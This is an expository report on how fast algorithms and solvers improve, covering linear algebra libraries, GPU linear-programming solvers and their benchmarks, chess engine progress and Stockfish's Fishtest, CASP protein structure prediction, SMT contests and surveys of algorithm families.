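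It is much harder to establish whether this kind of help sped up progress. LP researchers gained a similar convenience in the late 1970s from the portable Fortran codes MINOS and XMP, but about ten years of little progress followed.

### What BLAS and LAPACK standardised

Much scientific computing consists of a few operations on matrices, which are tables of numbers. The Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms (BLAS) are a standard list of these operations that fixes the name, inputs and result of each. The first list, from 1979, covered operations on single rows or columns. Later lists added multiplying a matrix by a column of numbers (1988) and multiplying two matrices (1990). LAPACK, a free library from 1992, uses these routines to solve systems of equations and similar problems.

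The standard specifies what each routine computes but not how to code it. A chip maker can write its own fast version of the matrix multiplication routine, and any program that calls the routine gets faster once someone links it to the new version.

The third list matters most for speed because its routines do so much arithmetic on each number. Adding two columns of length n takes n additions on 2n numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on only 3n² numbers, counting the result, so each number is used many times. This reuse saves a lot of time if the number is still in the cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor, because fetching it from main memory can take longer than dozens of multiplications.

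Suppose a plain program multiplies two 8-by-8 matrices, A and B, using a cache that holds 48 numbers and discards the least recently used first. To compute each entry of the result, the program goes along a row of A and down a column of B, multiplying and adding. Each row of the result requires all 64 numbers of B, which don't fit in the cache, so the program fetches B again for every row. That makes 512 fetches for B over the eight rows, plus 64 each for A and the result, or 640 in all.

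A blocked program cuts each matrix into four 4-by-4 blocks. The top-left block of the result is

C₁₁ = A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₂B₂₁

and the other three blocks follow the same pattern, so there are eight small products. Each involves three blocks, or 48 numbers, which just fit. The program makes at most 8 × 48 = 384 fetches. It does the same 512 multiplications as before in a different order. The saving grows with the size of the blocks. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and blocks of 64 by 64, the same reasoning gives about 69 billion fetches for the plain program and 3.2 billion for the blocked one. Real caches fetch several neighbouring numbers at a time, which changes the counts but not the idea.

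Getting the blocks right on a real processor is tedious. According to lecture slides from UC Riverside, a chip with three levels of cache needs three block sizes and twelve nested loops, and the best sizes change when other programs share the cache. Blocking for the caches alone still leaves the program slow, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, because the innermost code must also make good use of the processor's hundred or so registers, which hold the numbers it is currently working on.

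Three free projects took over this work in the late 1990s and early 2000s. ATLAS times many variants of its code when a user installs it and keeps the fastest. *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project* (Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra, 2000) presents it as a way for software to keep pace with new hardware. Kazushige Goto instead wrote the innermost loops of GotoBLAS by hand in assembly language for each processor. FFTW applies ATLAS's idea to the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. It times several ways of breaking up a transform on the user's machine and picks the fastest.

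### Where a 53,000-fold speedup comes from

In a 2020 article in *Science*, Charles Leiserson and colleagues made a short Python program for matrix multiplication run more than 60,000 times faster on the same computer. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023), from an MIT course, uses a similar test with two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The table shows the running times from the version in FastCode (2024), a set of teaching slides. The last column classifies what each change did.

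| Version | Running time | Gain over previous row | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 s | | |
| Java | 2,387 s | 8.8 | language |
| C | 1,156 s | 2.1 | language |
| Loops in a better order | 178 s | 6.5 | use of the cache |
| Compiler optimisation on | 54.6 s | 3.3 | compiler |
| Loops split among 18 cores | 3.04 s | 18.0 | parallelism |
| Recursive splitting into blocks | 1.30 s | 2.3 | use of the cache |
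| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 s | 1.9 | compiler |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 s | 1.8 | hand tuning |
| Intel's library (MKL) | 0.41 s | 0.95 | |

Grouping the gains by source and multiplying within each group gives speedups of about 18 times from the language, 18 from parallelism, 15 from the cache, 6 from the compiler and 1.8 from hand tuning. The compiler's gain from ordinary optimisation, 3.3 times, happens to equal Scott's average for everyday programs.

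All ten versions except perhaps Intel's do the same 69 billion multiplications, so the speedup does not come from a better mathematical method. In a same-machine comparison, all of it would still count as algorithmic progress. Starting from plain Python also exaggerates the total. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) describes Python as completely unsuited to this task, and almost nobody who needs large matrix products writes the loops in it.

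Comparing a tuned library with ordinary C code that already uses all the cores is a fairer measure of what the library adds. The gain is a factor of 3.04 / 0.41, or about 7.4. A programmer gets it by writing one line that calls the library, including from Python.

### Did the libraries leave a break?

Linking to a tuned library gives a one-time speedup to a program that mostly multiplies dense matrices. A 7.4-fold speedup would equal almost 18 years of progress at 12% a year. Solvers gain much less, because their matrices are almost entirely zeros and only part of their work is dense. If a solver spends a fifth of its time on dense products, speeding those up 7.4 times makes the whole solver only 1.2 times as fast.

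No jump in the LP record coincides with the arrival of a library. LAPACK and the BLAS routines for matrix products appeared early in the fast years from 1988 to 2004, so, as with CPLEX's callable library, their effect can't be separated from that of the new LP methods. GotoBLAS and its successors became widely available around the start of the standstill that Bixby dates from 2004. Koch and colleagues list highly optimised subroutines among the reasons LP solvers became faster between 2001 and 2020. These subroutines probably contributed to the ninefold gain gradually, as each new processor needed new tuning.

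The libraries changed which algorithms people wrote. The LAPACK developers adapted well-known methods, such as elimination for systems of equations, so that most of the computation happened in matrix products. These were old algorithms redesigned to suit a tool, and there is no good count of new algorithms from before and after the libraries to test whether new ones began to appear faster. The recent move of linear programming solvers to graphics processors is better documented.

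### Solving linear programs on graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of simple cores that work best when they all do the same operation on different numbers. In the experiments in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025), the GPU could do about 100 times as many arithmetic operations per second as the ordinary processor (CPU) and read memory about 15 times as fast.

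The classic LP methods can't make much use of this. Each step of the simplex method depends on the last, and the barrier method's systems of equations take a lot of memory. On 383 test problems that averaged 5 megabytes, one common way of solving these systems needed an average of 481 extra megabytes, while multiplying the constraint matrix by a vector needed 1 megabyte.

First-order methods use only such multiplications. The one behind the new solvers, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), comes from image processing. It keeps a plan and a price for each scarce resource, and adjusts them in turn. In the workshop problem from the start, a table takes 6 hours and 1 board and earns 50 euros, a bench takes 4 hours and 2 boards and earns 40 euros, and there are 24 hours and 6 boards. With t tables, b benches, a price h per hour and a price w per board, one step is

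t′ = t + 0.1 × (50 − 6h − w)
b′ = b + 0.1 × (40 − 4h − 2w)
h′ = h + 0.1 × (6T + 4B − 24), with T = 2t′ − t and B = 2b′ − b
w′ = w + 0.1 × (T + 2B − 6)

where any value that would fall below zero becomes zero. A product that earns more than its resources cost gets a bigger share of the plan, and a resource that the plan overuses gets more expensive. T and B look one step ahead, and without them the numbers can spiral outwards.

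The method starts from zero, and its first step gives 5 tables and 4 benches. This plan far exceeds the limits, so the prices jump to 6.80 euros an hour and 2 euros a board. The second step gives 5.72 tables and 4.88 benches, and the hourly price rises to 10.57 euros. Tables now cost more than they earn, so the third step cuts the plan to 4.06 tables and 4.01 benches. The values spiral toward the optimal plan of 3 tables and 1.5 benches, with prices of 7.50 euros an hour and 5 euros a board. At those prices the 24 hours and 6 boards are worth 210 euros, which equals the plan's earnings and proves that no plan can earn more.

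In this plain form the method is too slow for general use. Within 100,000 steps, it solved 113 of the 383 test problems to low accuracy and 48 to high accuracy. PDLP, a 2021 version that rescales the problem, restarts from averaged solutions and adjusts the step sizes, solved 371 to low accuracy and 334 to high accuracy. Both versions had the same step limit, so this gain is purely algorithmic.

The next table gives average solving times, in seconds, from Lu and Yang. Low accuracy means a relative error of at most 10⁻⁴, and high accuracy means at most 10⁻⁸. Problems are small if the constraint matrix has up to a million nonzero entries, medium if it has up to ten million, and large above that.

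| Solver | Accuracy | Presolve | Small (269) | Medium (94) | Large (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDLP in C++, CPU, 4 threads | low | no | 24.0 | 42.9 | 736 |
| cuPDLP, GPU | low | no | 8.6 | 14.8 | 111 |
| Gurobi's barrier method, CPU | low | no | 5.3 | 45.0 | 416 |
| cuPDLP, GPU | high | yes | 17.5 | 30.1 | 81 |
| Gurobi's barrier method, CPU | high | yes | 1.3 | 16.9 | 33 |

The GPU made the first-order method about three times as fast on small and medium problems and almost seven times as fast on large ones. Lu and Yang also report speedups of 5, 20 and 22 times, but those come from comparing a newer GPU solver with a slower research version on the CPU. At low accuracy and without presolve, cuPDLP was three to four times as fast as Gurobi's barrier method on medium and large problems. At high accuracy and with presolve, which is closer to how people use a commercial solver, the barrier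 method was faster at every size, and 13 times as fast on the small problems.

### How accurate the answers are

In the workshop, a relative error of 10⁻⁴ would allow the profit to be off by about 4 cents and the plan to overrun its 24 hours by about 9 seconds. That is good enough for many planning problems. A MIP solver needs more accuracy because it has to determine whether a variable is a whole number, and 2.9998 tables could be either an inexact 3 or a true fraction. The first-order solution therefore has to go through crossover, which is slow when its starting solution is poor.

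Developers have responded by moving the barrier method to GPUs as well. *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (2025) reports speedups often above tenfold on large problems, again at medium accuracy. In a high-accuracy example from *Mathematical Programming in the Era of AI* (Ye, 2026), the solver COPT, which Yinyu Ye's group helped to develop, took 460 seconds on a CPU and 225 on a GPU for a problem with ten million variables.

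### Mittelmann's benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

In independent tests, GPU solvers were only slightly ahead on typical problems. *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2025) compared solvers on 65 linear programs, using an Intel desktop processor and NVIDIA's H100, a much more expensive data-centre GPU. Solvers had to find an accurate solution, but not an exact corner of the feasible region. COPT averaged 21.2 seconds on the GPU and 25.3 on the CPU, while NVIDIA's own GPU solver, cuOpt, averaged 22.4. The original PDLP averaged 421 seconds on the CPU.

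The comparison slightly favours the GPU solvers because their time limit was 1,000 seconds, against 15,000 for the CPU solvers. COPT solved all 65 problems on the CPU, and cuOpt solved 62. Averages in such benchmarks usually count an unsolved problem at the time limit. If these do, counting cuOpt's three failures at 15,000 seconds would raise its average to about 27 seconds, slower than COPT on the CPU. Gurobi, CPLEX and Xpress are missing because their makers have withdrawn from these benchmarks. Mittelmann's companion benchmark, which requires an exact corner solution, lists only CPU solvers.

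By January 2026 cuOpt had taken first place, according to *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, a website that recalculates the scores. A virtual best solver, which uses the fastest solver for each problem, would have taken 31% as long as cuOpt. The methods evidently suit different problems, so a user who can run several of them gains far more than one would expect from the averages.

Developers' own rankings are less reliable. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that their solver HPR-LP has the best overall performance among GPU solvers for LP. In Mittelmann's test, HPR-LP took about three times as long as COPT's GPU version and was slower than Lu, Peng and Yang's cuPDLPx.

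GPU solvers are still unreliable on very large problems. In March 2026 Mittelmann ran four of them on twelve LPs with between 6 and 250 million variables, using NVIDIA's newer B200. cuPDLPx solved the most, eight. cuOpt solved six, and COPT solved five and ran out of memory on the other seven. All four failed on one shipping problem. But most CPU solvers can't attempt problems of this size, and the gains are very large when a GPU solver succeeds. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, solved an LP with 1.185 billion variables in 9.9 minutes on eight GPUs. An earlier CPU run, on quite different hardware, had taken 21 hours.

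### Hardware, library or algorithm

Solution times for zib03, an LP with 29 million variables that became public in 2008, show how several causes can contribute to a speedup. CPLEX's barrier method first solved it in 2009, in 139 days. Koch and colleagues later needed 16.5 hours with modern barrier codes on an 88-core machine. Ye reports 27 minutes for a first-order solver on a single H100 in 2023–24, at a lower accuracy, and 247 seconds on eight H100s in March 2026. The last improvement, a factor of 6.6, used eight times as many GPUs, so it could have come from the extra hardware alone. The 37-fold speedup from 16.5 hours to 27 minutes combines a new algorithm, new hardware and lower accuracy, and the published times don't separate their effects.

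Tests on fixed hardware separate software gains from hardware gains. On the same H100, Lu and colleagues found their solver 2.5 to 5 times as fast as cuPDLP on LPs taken from MIPLIB, less than two years after cuPDLP came out. GAMS tested two versions of cuOpt, about two months apart, on how quickly they find good solutions to MIP problems. On the same small NVIDIA machine, the new version more than halved the score, from 0.0887 to 0.0426 (lower is better). Moving the new version to the far more powerful B200 lowered the score only to 0.0383, so almost all of the total improvement came from software.

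CUDA, NVIDIA's toolkit for general computing on GPUs, was available for more than a decade with no recorded effect on LP solving. NVIDIA released it in 2007, but in 2020 Koch and colleagues knew of no leading LP or MIP solver that used GPUs. Solvers lacked an algorithm that suited the hardware until PDLP supplied one in 2021. The Julia version of cuPDLP appeared in November 2023, and by April 2024 COPT, HiGHS, cuOpt and Xpress all had their own versions. Ready-made GPU routines for sparse matrices surely helped them move that fast.

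GPUs have sped up solvers at most slightly on typical linear programs (LPs). COPT's GPU version was 19% faster than its CPU version in October 2025, which equals about a year and a half of LP progress at 12% a year, and most of that gain came from hardware. On very large LPs solved to low accuracy, the speedup has been a factor of ten or more.

Progress on LP may also have sped up since then. Ye says that LP solvers, including COPT, became 3.5 times as fast in four years, or 37% a year, excluding hardware gains. But the figure comes from someone connected to COPT, which was a young solver with easy gains left to make. Gurobi's 2024 and 2025 releases each improved its established LP methods by only a few percent, so the faster rate does not yet hold for the field as a whole.

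## Shared tests with a known start date: chess, protein structure and SMT

Compilers and libraries spread through a field over years, so it is hard to say when their effect should show up in the field's records, but a contest or shared testing system has a known start date. The CASP contest for protein researchers has run since 1994. A yearly contest for SMT solvers, which extend SAT with arithmetic and data types, has run since 2005, and developers of the chess program Stockfish have had a shared testing system, Fishtest, since 2013.

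### Chess ratings

Chess programs, or engines, get Elo ratings from the results of their games. If A has rating Rᴀ and B has rating Rʙ, and a draw counts as half a win, A's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rʙ − Rᴀ)/400))

*Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 50 points gives 57%. Adding points multiplies the odds, so the scale is already logarithmic. Dividing the size of a jump in points by the usual yearly gain gives the number of years of progress it represents.

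The people who run chess rating lists hold hardware fixed by making every engine play on the same type of computer with the same thinking time. A list can include programs from many different years because old engines still run and the rules of chess don't change.

Grace found that the best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Roughly half of the gain came from faster computers and the other half, about 25 points a year, from better software, though the estimates are noisy.

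The one large jump in her data came in 2008, when the engine Rybka 3 took the lead. The Swedish list, the main long-running record, overstates the jump because the testers moved some engines to a much faster computer at the same time, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts the Swedish jump as a four-year discontinuity and found no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

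The software's share of the gain is easier to see on CCRL, a rating list that kept the same hardware. In the forum discussion that followed Hair's *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, one user posted old CCRL ratings of 3,229 for Rybka 3 and 3,128 for its predecessor, both on four processors. At 25 points a year, that gain of about 100 points equals four years of software progress.

### Open-source engines

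Many chess programmers say that open-source engines brought a burst of progress. Robert Houdart said that his engine Houdini, the top engine in 2013, would be much weaker without ideas from the open-source engines Ippolit and Stockfish. But in Grace's data the top ratings hardly changed between 2008 and 2013, when those engines were freely available.

Shared code may have contributed to the earlier jump. The source code of Fruit, a strong engine, was public by mid-2005, and Rybka first appeared that December. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association ruled that Rybka's author had copied from Fruit and from Crafty, an older public engine, but he denied it. Even if the ruling is right, copying doesn't explain why Rybka was so much stronger than other engines whose authors could read the same code.

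### Why small improvements need thousands of games

Most improvements to a strong engine are worth only a few points, and few developers could measure that on their own. In Hair's tests, equally strong versions of Stockfish drew 64% of their games. At that draw rate, a 1,000-game match has a margin of error of about 13 points, and reducing it to 3 points takes about 18,500 games. Hair's games took about two minutes each, so testing one change this way would take one processor core 26 days.

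Gary Linscott built Fishtest in early 2013 to spread these games over volunteers' computers. Anyone can propose a change to Stockfish, and the volunteers' machines play the new version against the old one. According to *Stockfish Progression*, a blog post about Hair's measurements, more than 900 developers and testers had by then contributed more than 600 years of processor time and ideas for over 15,000 tests. By 2023, Fishtest had a capacity of tens of thousands of cores, according to the announcement of Stockfish 16.

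Fishtest needs fewer games because it uses a sequential test, which has no fixed length. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the new version is no better and that it is 7 points better. If we ignore draws, the new version should win 50% of its games under the first hypothesis and 51% under the second. Each win adds ln(0.51/0.50) = 0.0198 to a running total, and each loss adds ln(0.49/0.50) = −0.0202. The change passes if the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. These limits keep the chance of passing a change that is no better, or of failing one that is 7 points better, at about 5% each.

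If the new version really is 7 points better, the total rises by an average of only 0.0002 per game, and the test takes about 13,000 games. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 27,000. A version 200 points weaker would fail much sooner, after about 280 games.

The real system also counts draws. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* explains that it scores games in pairs, with five possible results per pair, which reduces the number of games needed. In a forum post in *sprt and margin of error*, Linscott says he chose the settings to detect small improvements. Such tests can still be long. One change from May 2025 passed a test of quick games after 31,648 games and a test of slower games after 177,720. The second test estimated the gain at about 1 point.

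### Stockfish before and after Fishtest

Hair measured the effect by running 57 versions of Stockfish on the same type of processor. Each version played 100 games against every other, which gave ratings accurate to within 6 to 8 points. The September 2012 release and the version from 21 February 2013 were equally strong, and two development versions from the winter between were 19 and 32 points weaker. Stockfish gained 216 points from February 2013 to February 2014, then about 90 points a year until December 2016.

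This is the clearest change in the rate of progress so far in any of the fields, and it began within months of a new tool's introduction. It also fits how the tool works. A team that can't measure a 5-point gain will sometimes accept changes that make the engine worse, which may be why the winter versions were weaker.

The size of the change is less certain, because there is little evidence about the earlier rate. According to the Stockfish team's release notes, version 2.2, from the start of 2012, was 10 points stronger than the one before it, and the gain from version 2.3 was very limited. A slow year or two may just have been a lull. Stockfish also started behind the leading engines, so some of its first-year gain was catching up. The versions Hair tested played only each other, in one-minute games. Games between versions of one engine tend to exaggerate its progress against other engines,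 and short games tend to produce larger rating gaps than long ones. But even half of 90 points would be well above the long-run software rate of 25.

It is harder to tell which part of Fishtest mattered, because the sequential test, hundreds of new contributors and a large supply of donated computing power all arrived at about the same time. Stockfish's rivals don't make a good comparison group. A participant in Hair's thread says that Komodo and Houdini improved almost as much, but their developers were also getting better testing tools in those years.

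### Neural-network evaluation

A chess engine looks ahead through many sequences of moves and scores the positions it reaches. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, NNUE, trained on the scores of millions of positions. Before then, Stockfish scored positions with rules that experts wrote by hand and tuned on Fishtest. The network's inputs describe where the pieces stand, and a typical move changes only a few of them. The engine can update the previous calculation instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor.

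Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo points, with a margin of about 2, over 60,000 games on Fishtest. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* puts the gain from the whole release at about 130 points. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the releases on one processor at three speeds. The table shows average yearly gains, except in the second row, which shows the total gain from version 11 to version 12.

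| Versions | Period | 8-second games | 60-second games | 144-second games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11 | Nov 2016 – Jan 2020 | 39 a year | 32 a year | 41 a year |
| 11 to 12 (neural network) | Jan – Sept 2020 | 168 in all | 105 in all | 90 in all |
| 12 to 15.1 | Sept 2020 – Dec 2022 | 72 a year | 48 a year | 36 a year |
| 15.1 to 18 | Dec 2022 – Jan 2026 | 21 a year | 10 a year | 17 a year |

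The times are each side's starting allowance, and players also get a little extra time for every move.

The network brought two to four years' worth of progress at once, depending on the speed of the games. It is an algorithm, not a tool. Like many of the ideas in CPLEX 6.5, it already existed elsewhere. Programmers had developed it for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Fishtest only measured the gain.

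Fishtest's effect on Stockfish's rate of improvement seems to have faded. Stockfish gained 90 points a year in Hair's data up to 2016, but 32 to 41 a year in the table's first row. The two sets of ratings are on different scales, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop would be expected if Fishtest gave a fixed boost while ideas got harder to find.

### Chess in 2026

The slowdown since 2022 partly reflects how Elo works. Two nearly perfect players would draw almost every game, so their ratings would be almost equal even if their software differed. *The Stockfish ELO problem* (Banks, 2022) quotes a forum test in which Stockfish 15's rating advantage fell from 82 points to 26 as the games got longer. It never lost in the slowest games, but it drew 91.7% of them.

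Thinking time is a better measure than Elo ratings at this level. The Stockfish team says that version 17, from September 2024, needs at most a sixth of the time that version 14, from July 2021, needs to analyse a game equally well. A sixfold speedup over that period works out to 76% a year, although Elo ratings barely rose for much of it.

Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a much larger neural network, topped the Swedish list in May 2023 with a rating of 3,610, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023).

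Stockfish 18 was released in January 2026, almost 17 months after version 17. Its developers report a gain of up to 46 points over version 17, while the Computer Chess Index shows a gain of 10 to 31. Stockfish 19 followed later in 2026, at most ten months after version 18, with a reported gain of up to 44 points. By the developers' own measure, progress was therefore at least 50% faster. This might be a sign of faster research, but it is only one release, both of the developers' figures are upper limits, and METR's August check of Stockfish on a fixed machine found no clear change in the rate of improvement.

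### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Contestants predict each protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and they cannot tune their methods to the unpublished answers.

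The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. The organisers lay the predicted shape over the real one and find the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of these four percentages. A score of about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement.

The table shows the best group's median score on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to copy from. The last column is for a separate, easier task, predicting which pairs of amino acids touch, and gives the share of the best group's predicted pairs that really do.

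| Round | Best median score, hardest proteins | Correct contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | roughly 30 to 40 | |
| 2014 | roughly 30 to 40 | 27% |
| 2016 | about 40 | 47% |
| 2018 | 58.9 | 70% |
| 2020 | 87.0 | |

The main score rose by at most about a point a year from 2006 to 2016, then by 47 points in four years, a gain that would have taken more than 40 years at the old rate. This estimate is rough because a percentage score is not logarithmic and each round has different proteins, but no reasonable correction would remove the jump.

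DeepMind's AlphaFold had the best results in 2018 and 2020, but the improvement started earlier. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes along with a mutation in the other. Cheap DNA sequencing gave researchers thousands of related sequences to search for such pairs, and neural networks then became much better at finding them. The share of predicted contacts that were correct nearly doubled from 2014 to 2016, while the main score hardly moved.

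In 2018 the two groups ranked behind DeepMind scored 52.5 and 52.4, also with neural networks, so other groups also achieved about two thirds of that year's gain over 2016. Most of the 2020 jump came from DeepMind alone, which redesigned its network to produce the three-dimensional shape directly and trained it on about 170,000 known structures. Laboratories had been depositing these structures in a public database since 1971.

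CASP had been running for 24 years when the jump began, so its arrival can't be the direct cause. Deep-learning software, graphics processors and the public database are more plausible causes, but they came together with new methods and far more sequences, and the scores can't separate their effects. CASP may have made the problem more attractive to an outside lab by providing a respected measure of success.

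A tool did come shortly before the next jump. DeepMind published the code of AlphaFold 2 in July 2021 and a version for groups of proteins that bind together later that year. In the 2022 round, the best scores for predicting how such proteins fit together almost doubled, and many of the strongest entries built on DeepMind's code. Much of that gain came from the new version, which counts as an algorithm, so only the improvements other teams added are evidence of the released code's effect as a tool.

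### SMT solvers

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. Suppose a formula requires x + y > 10, x < 4 and y < 5. A SAT solver treats each condition as a separate true-or-false variable and sets all three to true. An arithmetic routine then finds that x + y must be less than 9, so the SAT solver adds the clause that at least one of the three is false and continues its search. People use SMT solvers to check whether programs and chip designs can go wrong.

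SMT researchers share a library of problems in a common format, SMT-LIB, and hold a yearly contest, SMT-COMP, on problems from it. The contest's scores are not a record of progress, because a solver that never changes could solve a smaller share of the problems each year. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, explain that the organisers remove every problem that all solvers finished in under a second in the contests of 2018 to 2024. They choose most of the others at random and make sure to include new kinds. They also slightly alter each problem's text so that solvers can't recognise it.

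SMT does not seem to have a counterpart to the SAT Museum, though some of the material for one exists. In *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, a report on a 2025 seminar, Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues describe a new database that combines details of the SMT-LIB problems with the results of every past contest. It would show the year in which solvers first solved each problem, but not how much of the change came from faster computers. Until someone reruns the old solvers, SMT can't be used as evidence for or against the idea that a shared test speeds up progress.

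### What a shared test changes

A shared test makes progress visible, which can bring people into a field. In the seminar report, Markus Hecher says that counting the solutions of a logical formula was a niche subject when its contest began in 2020. He credits growing interest since then with producing new solving approaches and a way to check the answers. This is an organiser's view of his own contest, but a test could plausibly change the rate of progress in this way without making any program faster.

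Researchers also direct their effort towards whatever a test contains. In automated planning, organisers included problems that standard methods struggle to set up, and new research on such problems followed. But the seminar's panel warned that organisers often take problems from areas where current solvers already do well. Progress on those problems then looks faster than progress on the tasks that users care about. Grace makes the similar point that easily measured abilities may improve faster than others, especially when researchers use the measure to guide their work.

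The third effect is tuning. Malte Helmert said at the seminar that a type of problem is of no further use to a planning contest once it is public, because the main difficulty is adapting to unseen types. CASP avoids tuning by using unpublished protein structures, and the SMT organisers limit it by rewriting their problems. Both remedies make it harder to compare results across years. Rerunning old programs on a fixed set of problems allows that comparison but brings back the problem of tuning.

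### The missing "before"

We can't tell whether a test sped up progress from scores that begin with the test. CASP scores start in 1994, so they don't measure how fast protein structure prediction was improving before then. The same is true of MIPLIB.

The start date also isn't random, because organisers set up a contest once there are several rival programs to compare. By then the field is probably already growing, so the contest may get undue credit for fast progress in its first few years.

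One remedy is to run programs that predate the test on its problems, but a new test often comes with a new file format. For example, before the contests in answer set programming, a relative of SAT, solvers had no common problems and used incompatible input languages, so researchers would have to translate the test's problems into each old language.

Chess largely avoids the problem because engines are tested by playing each other. This is why Stockfish has any record from before Fishtest, though a thin one. Developers could easily extend it by running every release since 2008 through Hair's procedure, with a few engines from other teams as opponents. The results would show whether Stockfish had really stalled before Fishtest or had just had a slow year.

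## Surveys of many algorithms at once

People have kept long records of progress in linear programming, SAT and chess partly because these fields improved so much. In 2010 the council of scientists that advises the US president wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) point out that this claim rested on a single example, Bixby's work on linear solvers, and they measured a much wider sample of algorithms.

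Sherry and Thompson listed the problems that 57 computer science textbooks treat as important, using one textbook per subfield and decade since the 1960s. They grouped all the exact algorithms for each problem into a family. The family for sorting a list by comparing its items, for example, has 18 members. They identified 113 families and traced their histories through more than 1,137 research papers. Not counting the original algorithms, they found 163 improvements, an average of 1.4 per family.

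### Scoring an improvement

A new algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the family's worst-case running time on large inputs. Computer scientists describe that time by how it grows with the input size n. A method that never needs more than some fixed multiple of n² steps has running time O(n²), whether the multiple is 1 or 50. Sherry and Thompson drop the multiple and divide:

improvement = operations of the old algorithm at size n / operations of the new algorithm at size n

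For a yearly rate they take the t-th root of the total improvement over t years and subtract 1.

One example of an algorithm family is the maximum subarray problem, which asks for the run of neighbouring numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, −6, 1, the best run is 4, −1, 2, which adds up to 5. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a brute-force method that adds up the numbers between every possible start and end, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. He then reduced this to n², which is possible by keeping a running total as the end moves right. Shamos split the list in half and found the best run in each half and across the middle, handling each half the same way.

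Kadane's method of 1982 reads the list once. At each number it records the largest sum of a run ending there, which is the larger of the number alone and the number plus the previous record. For the list above, the records are 3, −2, 4, 3, 5, −1 and 1, and the answer is the largest of these, 5.

| Method | Operations | Gain at n = 1,000 | Gain at n = 1 million | Gain at n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
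| Brute force (1977) | n³ | | | |
| Grenander's second method | n² | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Shamos (1978) | n log n | 100 | 50,000 | 33 million |
| Kadane (1982) | n | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| All three steps | | 1 million | 10^12 | 10^18 |

These totals come to 37%, 87% and 157% a year when spread over the 44 years from 1977 to the survey. But the whole gain arrived within five years, and no further gain is possible because any method has to read all n numbers at least once. It makes little sense to express such a step in years of usual progress, because the usual yearly factor is 1 and the conversion would divide by its logarithm, which is zero.

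Ignoring the fixed multiple would overstate progress if newer algorithms had slower growth but did much more work per item. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing the step counts of the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and the improvements were nearly the same with the multiple included. Fast matrix multiplication is a known exception. As far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever implemented the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 or its successors, because the multiples are so large.

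### Half the families hardly moved

| Problem size | Median family's gain per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half the families improved little or not at all, even at the largest size, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, or more than elevenfold. One example from the fast group is finding the search tree that gives the fastest lookups for a set of data. The obvious method takes exponential time, so each extra item multiplies the work. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to n³, and Hu and Tucker reached n log n the same year.

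Linear programming looks fairly ordinary against this sample. The 12% a year that Koch and colleagues measured lies between the sample's medians for a thousand and a million items, though the comparison is loose because the figures measure different things.

Sherry and Thompson also found that discovery slowed down. In the 1970s researchers opened 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of existing ones. Both rates fell in later decades. The easy ideas may have run out, or researchers may have moved to approximate methods. The best-supported explanation is that many problems already had optimal algorithms. Emily Liu and colleagues later found that for 64% of the surveyed algorithms, a proof rules out any better growth rate. The share of families improved each decade can therefore fall even if researchers keep improving the rest at a steady rate. For example, if only 36% of families can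 still improve and a third of those do so in a decade, the survey would show a 12% improvement rate.

### Smooth curves in six domains

Grace had asked a similar question eight years earlier with the opposite method, looking at how well programs performed in six fields: SAT, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. On a logarithmic scale, gains from software were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If hardware makes programs 10,000 times as fast over two decades, software therefore adds a further factor of between 100 and 10,000. The later measurements of solvers fit reasonably well. On the same scale, LP's 12% a year is about three quarters of the 16% from hardware, and MIP's 22% is about a third more than the gain from hardware.

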